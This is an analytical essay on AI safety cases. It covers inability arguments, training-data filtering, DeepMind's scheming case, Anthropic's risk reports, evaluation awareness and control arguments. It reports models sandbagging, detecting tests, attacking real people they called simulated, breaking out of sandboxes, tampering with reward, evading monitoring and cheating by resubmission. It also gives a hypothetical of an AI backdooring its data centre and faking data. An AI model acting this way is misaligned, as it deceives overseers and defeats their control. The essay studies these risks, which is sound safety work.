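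Step 5 is usually hard to support because researchers don't fully understand when fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability. Filtering makes this step easier to support if the developer has also trained a twin model on unfiltered data. If the same fine-tuning raises the twin to a high score and the filtered model still fails, the developer has good evidence that the fine-tuning can reveal the knowledge when a model has it.

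The other steps need more care. Step 3 may fail because filtered models can still use facts that someone else supplies. Step 6 depends on the weights staying private, because restoring filtered knowledge can take little effort. Under Clymer and colleagues' definition, inability must hold even if the developer releases the model with no restrictions. By that standard, an argument that needs private weights is partly a control argument.

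For step 7, they accept that testers will always miss some routes to harm, so they want a margin of safety. The developer would show that the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks, so a clever new way of using it would be unlikely to make it dangerous.

### Reusing the argument for misalignment

Suppose the same filtered model works as a coding agent inside an AI company, and the threat is that it alters the results of safety research. The developer would have to show that the model can't do this. Altering the results would require the model to edit research code, predict how a change would affect the results, and get the change past a reviewer.

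The filter doesn't help prevent this, because such sabotage takes no rare knowledge. For example, letting some test questions leak into the training data would make a safety method look better than it is. Honest researchers do this by mistake, and any model that can run the experiment knows enough to do it on purpose.

Customers would also not want a model that fits step 3, because they pay for the same skills that sabotage requires. A developer might claim that its model lacks long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal unattended over a long period, but the developer is probably trying to build that ability.

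Tests for the ability to sabotage are also less trustworthy than tests for weapons knowledge, because the suspect is the model taking the test rather than a future user. The model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning should expose some sandbagging, but Clymer and colleagues list several ways that fine-tuning can fail. The model may know a different method from the one in the examples, there may be too few examples, or an advanced model may resist the training.

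CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the UK AI Security Institute, states that models could sandbag when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence of them doing so spontaneously. This is some reassurance, but developers have since released much more capable models.

A developer in this position can make the narrower claim that the model could do the harm but couldn't hide it. This argument is better because acting in secret under close watch is harder than writing code, and customers have less reason to pay for that ability. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both used versions of this argument.

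### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, set out Google DeepMind's argument that its 2025 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm by scheming. It uses two abilities: stealth (reasoning about oversight and getting round it) and situational awareness (reasoning about its own situation). The argument has two premises:

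- Causing severe harm by scheming requires both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness.
- The model lacks at least one of them.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are. The conclusion still holds if the model has one of the abilities but not the other. DeepMind found no concerning level of either ability in the models it tested. It concluded that a model that fails its tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm this way in real deployment.

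Six outside reviewers then each spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they praise the case's clarity but dispute both its premises.

A strong objection to a safety case that rests on a model's limited skill at deception is that serious harm doesn't require great skill at deception. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, the damage came from access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary checks.

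DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold, so CrowdStrike is the relevant example. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so it doesn't prove that a schemer would succeed. But if an honest mistake can get past the checks, a deliberate change that looks like the same mistake probably can too.

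DeepMind supports the first premise by comparing AI systems with employees. Oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues see this as an intuitive analogy rather than evidence. AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people have time to check, and many copies can fail in the same way at once.

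On the second premise, the reviewers think the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks these abilities in deployment. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging.

The reviewers also worried about how long the case would stay valid. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make an assistant more useful, so DeepMind will be working to add abilities that its safety case assumes are absent. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

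Some of their other criticisms may be too harsh. They had little contact with DeepMind, set out to argue that the system was unsafe, and applied the standards for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or meant it only as research. A research paper doesn't need a full hazard analysis, but the CrowdStrike objection and the lack of an expiry condition are problems in either case.

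The safety case in DeepMind's paper concerns a 2025 model. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, but that later date is no reason to apply the safety case's conclusion to newer models.

### How Anthropic's risk claims changed

Anthropic has published a series of risk reports, so readers can follow what happens to inability claims as models improve. The first, a pilot (Anthropic, 2025), assessed Claude Opus 4 and set terms for extending its conclusions to later models. Opus 4.1 met those terms, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The terms are a good example of an expiry condition because readers could use them to tell when the old argument no longer applied.

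Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who describes the pilot in *Lessons from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), says that models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The pilot's safety case therefore could not simply rest on the claim that the model was harmless.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model was unable to undermine the company's alignment assessment, partly on the grounds that it had limited reliability on complex tasks. Such an argument is unlikely to hold for long, since developers want each new model to be more reliable on these tasks.

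By April, Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff used heavily as an autonomous agent. The company listed six ways such a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including putting backdoors in code and copying itself to outside computers. It acknowledged that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved, and that limits on the model's access could not by themselves rule out any of the six. It also relied less than before on the good record of earlier models, because the jump in ability was larger than usual. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

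Anthropic considered the same model its best aligned so far. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company's explanation that the risk comes mainly from greater capability. Developers give a more capable model harder work and less supervision, so its failures, though rarer, can do more damage. An improved alignment score therefore doesn't prove that the total risk has fallen.

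The rating was still "very low" when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. But the company's judgement that the model was unable to help create novel weapons had become much less clear-cut. The inability argument was therefore weakening for misuse too, where it works best.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. Once models reach the top of a test, the developer can't use that test to show a margin of safety.

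The August report still depends on a claim about what models cannot do. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report's most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Several other claims build on this one. For example, Anthropic has not seen severe hidden misalignment, and if models are bad at hiding it, there is probably little of it.

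The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this claim were false. He thinks it is probably true for now, but he objects that Anthropic would not necessarily notice misbehaviour even if the models did nothing to hide it. In the cybersecurity tests that led to attacks on real systems, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. The review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

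This is a serious weakness in the argument. Anthropic had the transcripts but had not examined them closely enough. A model that is bad at hiding its actions can still do harm where monitoring has gaps, just as a faulty update can crash millions of computers without anyone hiding it. A claim that a model can't act covertly is therefore reassuring only to the extent that monitoring would catch what it does openly.

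The claim itself may also be weakening. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. This doesn't refute the August claim, because a model could be among the best tested and still be poor at both. But it does mean the developer should repeat the tests for each new model.

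A developer should act differently once an inability claim fails, which is the purpose of giving the claim an expiry condition. For example, Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

### Why good behaviour in tests is hard to use

Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause harm, it may want to argue instead that the model is trustworthy. The developer would show that the model behaves well in many test situations and argue that it will keep doing so after release. Clymer and colleagues see two main difficulties with this argument. Deployment may differ from the tests, and the model may fail only on rare inputs that the tests miss.

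A model that recognises tests makes the first difficulty much worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and may behave the same either way. But almost all the evidence then comes from a model that suspects it is being tested.

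Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent test scenarios and sees no misbehaviour. It could normally say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of those runs, and only the other 40 show how it behaves unobserved, the rate could be as high as 7 per cent at the same confidence level. Even that limit may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

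According to the forum post on the August report, Anthropic considers its alignment assessment robust to this problem. Thezvi is sceptical, arguing that awareness of testing undermines the results most when a model is dangerously misaligned, because such a model has the strongest reason to behave well when it suspects a test. He also questions Anthropic's view that misalignment is less worrying when it appears only in certain contexts. One such context could be when the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

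OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company supplements its fixed tests with other checks, including monitoring during training and internal use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work is probably the most useful of these for a safety case, because the model's behaviour has real consequences there and no one has to make a test look convincing.

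Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the UK institute's evaluation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model again convinced itself that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies.

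They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. A reviewer should therefore give bad behaviour in a suspected test more weight than good behaviour, which is weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere. Bad behaviour still counts because the model might also excuse a real attack by saying it thought the situation was simulated.

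### What can replace an inability claim

The most practical replacement is a control argument. The developer assumes the model is trying to cause harm, asks a red team to plan the best attack it can, and measures whether the safeguards stop it. Clymer and colleagues think control arguments could remain useful for more powerful systems than inability arguments can. Control arguments would eventually fail if models found ways around the safeguards that no red team had considered.

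Outsiders need enough access to check such an argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss harm that occurs while a company uses the model internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has a commercial interest in this because it sells evaluation and monitoring services, but three months passed before Anthropic discovered its first incident, which supports the point.

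Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety in older industries, want a larger change. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they object that AI safety cases tend to call a system safe because the developer's tests found no problem. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not merely because the test planes didn't crash. Without that history, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

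A developer's record of its decisions should include changes to pretraining that limit a model's weapons abilities. Data filtering therefore belongs in a full safety case as one of several measures, even though it can't support a claim that the model is unable to act against its developer.

### A reviewer's checklist

Anyone judging an inability claim should be able to state the threat it covers, the abilities it assumes are absent, the condition under which it expires and what will replace it. The table lists these for the filtered model and for Anthropic's August claim. The expiry conditions and replacements are suggestions that no developer has adopted.

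| | Filtered model and biological weapons | Anthropic's August 2026 claim about covert capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Threat covered | An untrained person who asks the model for help. It does not cover a misaligned agent | Deliberate sabotage, escape or similar acts by a misaligned model. It does not cover honest mistakes |
| Abilities assumed absent | Specific knowledge of pathogens and laboratory methods | Planning and acting against oversight without leaving signs that monitors would catch |
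| Expiry condition | The weights leak, the model gets new tools, or fine-tuning restores the knowledge | A new model reliably completes covert tasks, reaches the top of the tests, or works where nobody is monitoring it |
| What replaces the claim | Checks on who can use the model, and monitoring of their requests | Safeguards that a red team has tried to defeat, with outside evaluators able to inspect them |

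If the developer gives no expiry condition, the reviewer should apply the claim only to the model, tools and setting the developer tested. If nothing is ready to replace the claim, the developer should start building the replacement while the model is still well below the danger level, because the next model may be close to that level or past it.

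## Deciding how much effort data-level work should get

A filter that makes a model less useful to terrorists could still raise the total risk if its success led the developer to neglect misalignment. The fourth premise of the case against data-level measures is that this will happen. That is a claim about how companies behave, so experiments on models can't settle it.

### How displacement would work

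The worry is a causal claim with three steps:

1. Data-level work produces results that are cheap and easy to measure.
2. The results persuade managers, regulators and the public that the developer is dealing with safety.
3. The developer then gives misalignment less staff, compute and time than it otherwise would have.

Misalignment research rarely produces results as easy to summarize as those of filtering research. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, says in one sentence that simple filters reduce hazardous capabilities and vulnerability to fine-tuning attacks while maintaining performance. It describes the results as preliminary, but a busy manager could easily remember only the main finding. By contrast, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) went through several rounds of revision with two review teams and concluded that the risk was very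 low but not completely negligible. Both teams agreed with the rating but still had doubts about some of the evidence.

The third step is much harder to establish, because it depends on what the developer would have done without the filter.

### Company plans in 2024 and 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman, who grades AI companies on safety, described the imbalance early, in *Companies’ safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI* (2024). He read the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul. All four documents relied on roughly the same argument. The company would test each model for dangerous capabilities before release and, if it found any above a threshold, add mitigations, mainly ways to stop users from using those capabilities.

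The plans did not cover a model that schemes while working inside the company. In one of the post's examples, an AI working as a programmer adds a backdoor to code that runs in its own data centre. It takes control of the machines and shows the staff faked data for a month while it becomes more powerful. Blocking dangerous answers to customers would not prevent this. Stein-Perlman treats Anthropic as a partial exception because the company had promised to expand its plan before developing models that posed a risk of escape.

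The post barely mentions data-level work. One footnote quotes OpenAI listing "redacting training data" among its possible mitigations. Stein-Perlman called inability arguments for the models of the time straightforward and solid.

A year later, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Stein-Perlman found that companies could no longer argue that their models were incapable of serious harm in biology. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, so they now had to show that their safeguards worked. Anthropic and OpenAI published decent evidence that their classifiers blocked dangerous answers. DeepMind revealed almost nothing about its safeguards, and Stein-Perlman thought xAI's claims were dubious.

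The plans for misalignment were much less developed. Anthropic promised to write a safety argument once its models could do the work of a junior researcher. DeepMind's plan was good in the abstract but had too little detail to be credible, and OpenAI didn't make clear what would trigger its safeguards. xAI planned to measure how often its model lied in certain situations and then train or prompt it to be more honest. That approach would miss a model that schemed subtly.

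Stein-Perlman thinks misuse through a company's own service is the smaller problem. He argues that developers largely know how to prevent it, that criminals can use other models anyway, and that everyone will notice the danger before it becomes catastrophic. The last claim is the weakest, because the first successful attack with an engineered pathogen could itself be a catastrophe.

His two analyses are good evidence that companies put misuse first, but they are not good evidence that data-level work was the reason. The safeguards that were further ahead by 2025 were classifiers that check a model's answers, not filters on its training text. The neglect he described in 2024 also came before the filtering studies of 2025 and 2026, so their results can't have caused it.

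### What would show displacement

The most direct evidence would be a company's staffing and compute for each safety team before and after it adopted a filter, compared with the same figures at a similar company that didn't adopt one. A decision to cancel a misalignment safeguard would also count if the company gave a filter or a low capability score as its reason.

Very little of this is public. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, the Future of Life Institute asked how many full-time technical staff worked on each safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. Z.ai said its safety centre had more than ten, but they work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one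 transatlantic flight. Even an accurate total wouldn't show whether filtering had taken people away from other work.

The closest thing to a documented case is Anthropic's 2025 judgment that Claude Opus 4 was below a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's policy required a full argument about misalignment only after a model crossed that threshold, so the judgment postponed the requirement. Bowman and colleagues say that, until then, the policy had come into force mainly for misuse.

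But the finding was about the model's ability to do research, which no filter had removed. Anthropic wrote the report anyway, as practice, and doing so led it to change its training to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. Once its models were close to the threshold, it committed to writing such reports for future frontier models, according to a company statement quoted in SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing*. Under the policy, a company less interested in misalignment could have done nothing before that point.

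### Neglect with other causes

Companies may neglect misalignment for reasons unrelated to data. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged OpenAI to rebuild lost safety team capacity. In the 2026 index, existential safety was the weakest of six areas, and no company scored above D+ in it. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors might do. Competition is a simpler explanation for the weakened pledges than satisfaction with data filtering.

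Anthropic's account of 2026 shows what kinds of work competed for staff inside the company. By spring, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them, partly because a person had to review each one that the automated monitors flagged. In April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security.

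So one kind of work can displace another at an AI company, but here security displaced product development and some research, and checks on training tasks fell behind because the company was building the tasks so quickly. The episode also suggests that a company can move people within weeks when it considers a problem urgent. If competition is the main cause of neglect, cancelling a filtering project would do little to reduce misalignment, because the company could just as easily spend the savings on its next product.

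### Replies to the displacement worry

Filtering may need so few people that it takes little away from other work. Running a filter takes little computation compared with training, and a developer can reuse most of the work for its next model. The staff time needed is less clear, since someone has to define the forbidden subject, check for collateral damage and repeat the tests after each round of training. A large company could easily spare the staff, but at a start-up with a handful of safety researchers, this might take up much of their time.

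Filtering might also free effort by reducing the work needed on misuse safeguards, though probably not by much for now. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, so the developer still needs classifiers and monitoring.

A better reply is that alignment pretraining is itself misalignment work, so it competes with other misalignment research for budget but doesn't give a company an excuse to ignore misalignment. Filtering can help too. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's 2024 post proposes sting operations, in which the developer gives a model realistic chances to misbehave, and recommends removing discussion of them from the initial training data. A model that has never read about sting operations should be less likely to recognise one.

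Companies also do more about misalignment in public than they did in 2024. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its standard internal coding agents for misalignment, including their reasoning, which addresses part of what Stein-Perlman found missing. Four companies took part in METR's assessment of their internal models, and METR tentatively plans to repeat it in late 2026. When Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low in April, it added that it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low, so the reassuring rating hasn't obviously made it complacent.

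This growth makes it unlikely that filtering research strongly displaced misalignment work, because both were growing over the same period. Misalignment work might still have grown faster without filtering. Progress is also uneven. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* notes that neither Google DeepMind's document on Gemini 3.1 nor xAI's on Grok 4.1 has a substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model.

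### When AI agents do the alignment research

For some failures, misalignment work is no longer slow and expensive compared with filtering, contrary to the assumption behind the displacement worry. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failures, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

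Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and train the model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

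(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which drops to zero if any test fails to improve. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or instruction following. They also kept one safety test hidden from the agents.

The agents' top-scoring methods improved on the original model in all ten hidden tests. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

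At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128. The researchers paid human participants $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 each for eight hours. These figures exclude the cost of the graphics processors and of building the tests. The agents also had an advantage because, unlike the people, they could see their scores and try again. Their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed. The result is still strong evidence that reducing a measurable failure in a small model has become cheap.

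In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and could change only its post-training data. After about 60 hours, the agent found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Good data can evidently improve alignment a lot at this stage, but the experiment didn't test whether changing the pretraining text would do the same. In a separate test on small models, the researchers restricted either the data or the training objective that agents could use, and the objective mattered more.

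Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is also the main doubt about alignment pretraining. They warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and experiments on those failures would take much longer. They also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

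Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why success on measurable failures may not extend to the rest of alignment research. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it a chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to judge how much indirect tests reveal about it. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment a developer could deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

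They expect AI-written research to make these errors harder to catch, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes reviewers miss, much as imperfect grading leaves subtle lies. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite the argument and limit their claims to failures that existing tests can measure.

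The worry about displacement should therefore change. It now takes little effort to get measurable results on misalignment too, and a company could use lower deception scores to justify neglecting failures that no test captures. A developer with access to such agents should let them work on the measurable failures, and assign its experienced researchers to long tasks and to judging whether the evidence is convincing as a whole.

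### An allocation with invented numbers

The weights in this example are invented. Suppose a developer faces 100 units of risk, 30 from misuse and 70 from misalignment, and data-level work removes half of whatever risk it can reach. It can reach all the misuse risk, so 15 units of that remain. If it can reach a share s of the misalignment risk, the amount left is

70 × (1 − s/2)

| Share of misalignment risk reached | Misuse left | Misalignment left | Total left |
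|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 63 | 78 |
| 60% | 15 | 49 | 64 |

The reduction in misuse is the same in both rows, so the dispute about where misalignment comes from matters little to whether to filter out weapons knowledge. It matters much more for documents about well-behaved AI, which would remove 7 units in the first case and 21 in the second.

Now suppose the same staff could instead repair flawed training tasks and remove 16 units of misalignment risk. The documents are the better use of their time only if 35s is greater than 16, so the documents must reach more than about 46 per cent of misalignment risk.

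The assumption that data-level work removes half of the risk it reaches is also disputable. If documents reached 60 per cent of misalignment risk, but reinforcement learning weakened their effect so that they removed only a sixth of that risk, they would be worth 7 units, the same as in the first row. The decision should therefore depend on the share of misalignment risk that documents remove and that stays removed after reinforcement learning. Tracing the Claude blackmail to pretraining suggests that documents can reach some important failures, but tests with rewarded cheating suggest that their effect on other failures may not last.

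New evidence also supports repairing tasks. Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier training runs or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring. It had not misbehaved to this degree before the training. Putting so many flawed tasks together exaggerates the effect they would have in a normal run, but Anthropic says such flaws contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

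In this example, a weapons filter that removes 15 units of misuse risk would increase the total risk only if it led the developer to cancel work that would have removed more than 15 units of misalignment risk, or about 21 per cent of all misalignment risk. Losing one researcher to the filtering team would be unlikely to add that much risk, but cancelling the monitoring of internal agents might. A developer can guard against this by budgeting for misalignment separately and not treating a low score on a weapons test as a reason to cut that budget.

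### If the deadline is before 2030

A developer that expects extremely dangerous models before 2030 has about three years to act. A weapons filter requires a new pretraining run, and there may be few such runs left in that time. The developer can add documents about well-behaved AI near the end of base-model training, as Tice and colleagues found. Repaired tasks start to help in the next round of reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's overhaul of its environments took about a month.

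A deadline also limits how long the developer can spend finding out which approach is better. Suppose it thinks 20 and 60 per cent are equally likely values for the share of misalignment risk that documents can reach. The documents would then remove 14 units on average, less than the 16 from repairing tasks, so without more evidence it should repair the tasks. A perfect test would let it choose the documents when they were worth 21 units and the repairs otherwise, for an average of

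(21 + 16) / 2 = 18.5 units

Suppose the staff can do nothing else during the test, and the benefit of either approach is proportional to the time left afterwards. The test is then worthwhile only if it takes less than 2.5 / 18.5, or about 13.5 per cent, of the time available. That is about 16 months if the developer has ten years, and about five months if it has three.

A developer could start repairing tasks immediately while a small team tests the documents. Automated researchers could do much of the work of preparing the documents and scoring the results. But they couldn't greatly shorten the long reinforcement learning runs needed to see whether the benefit lasts, so those runs should start first.
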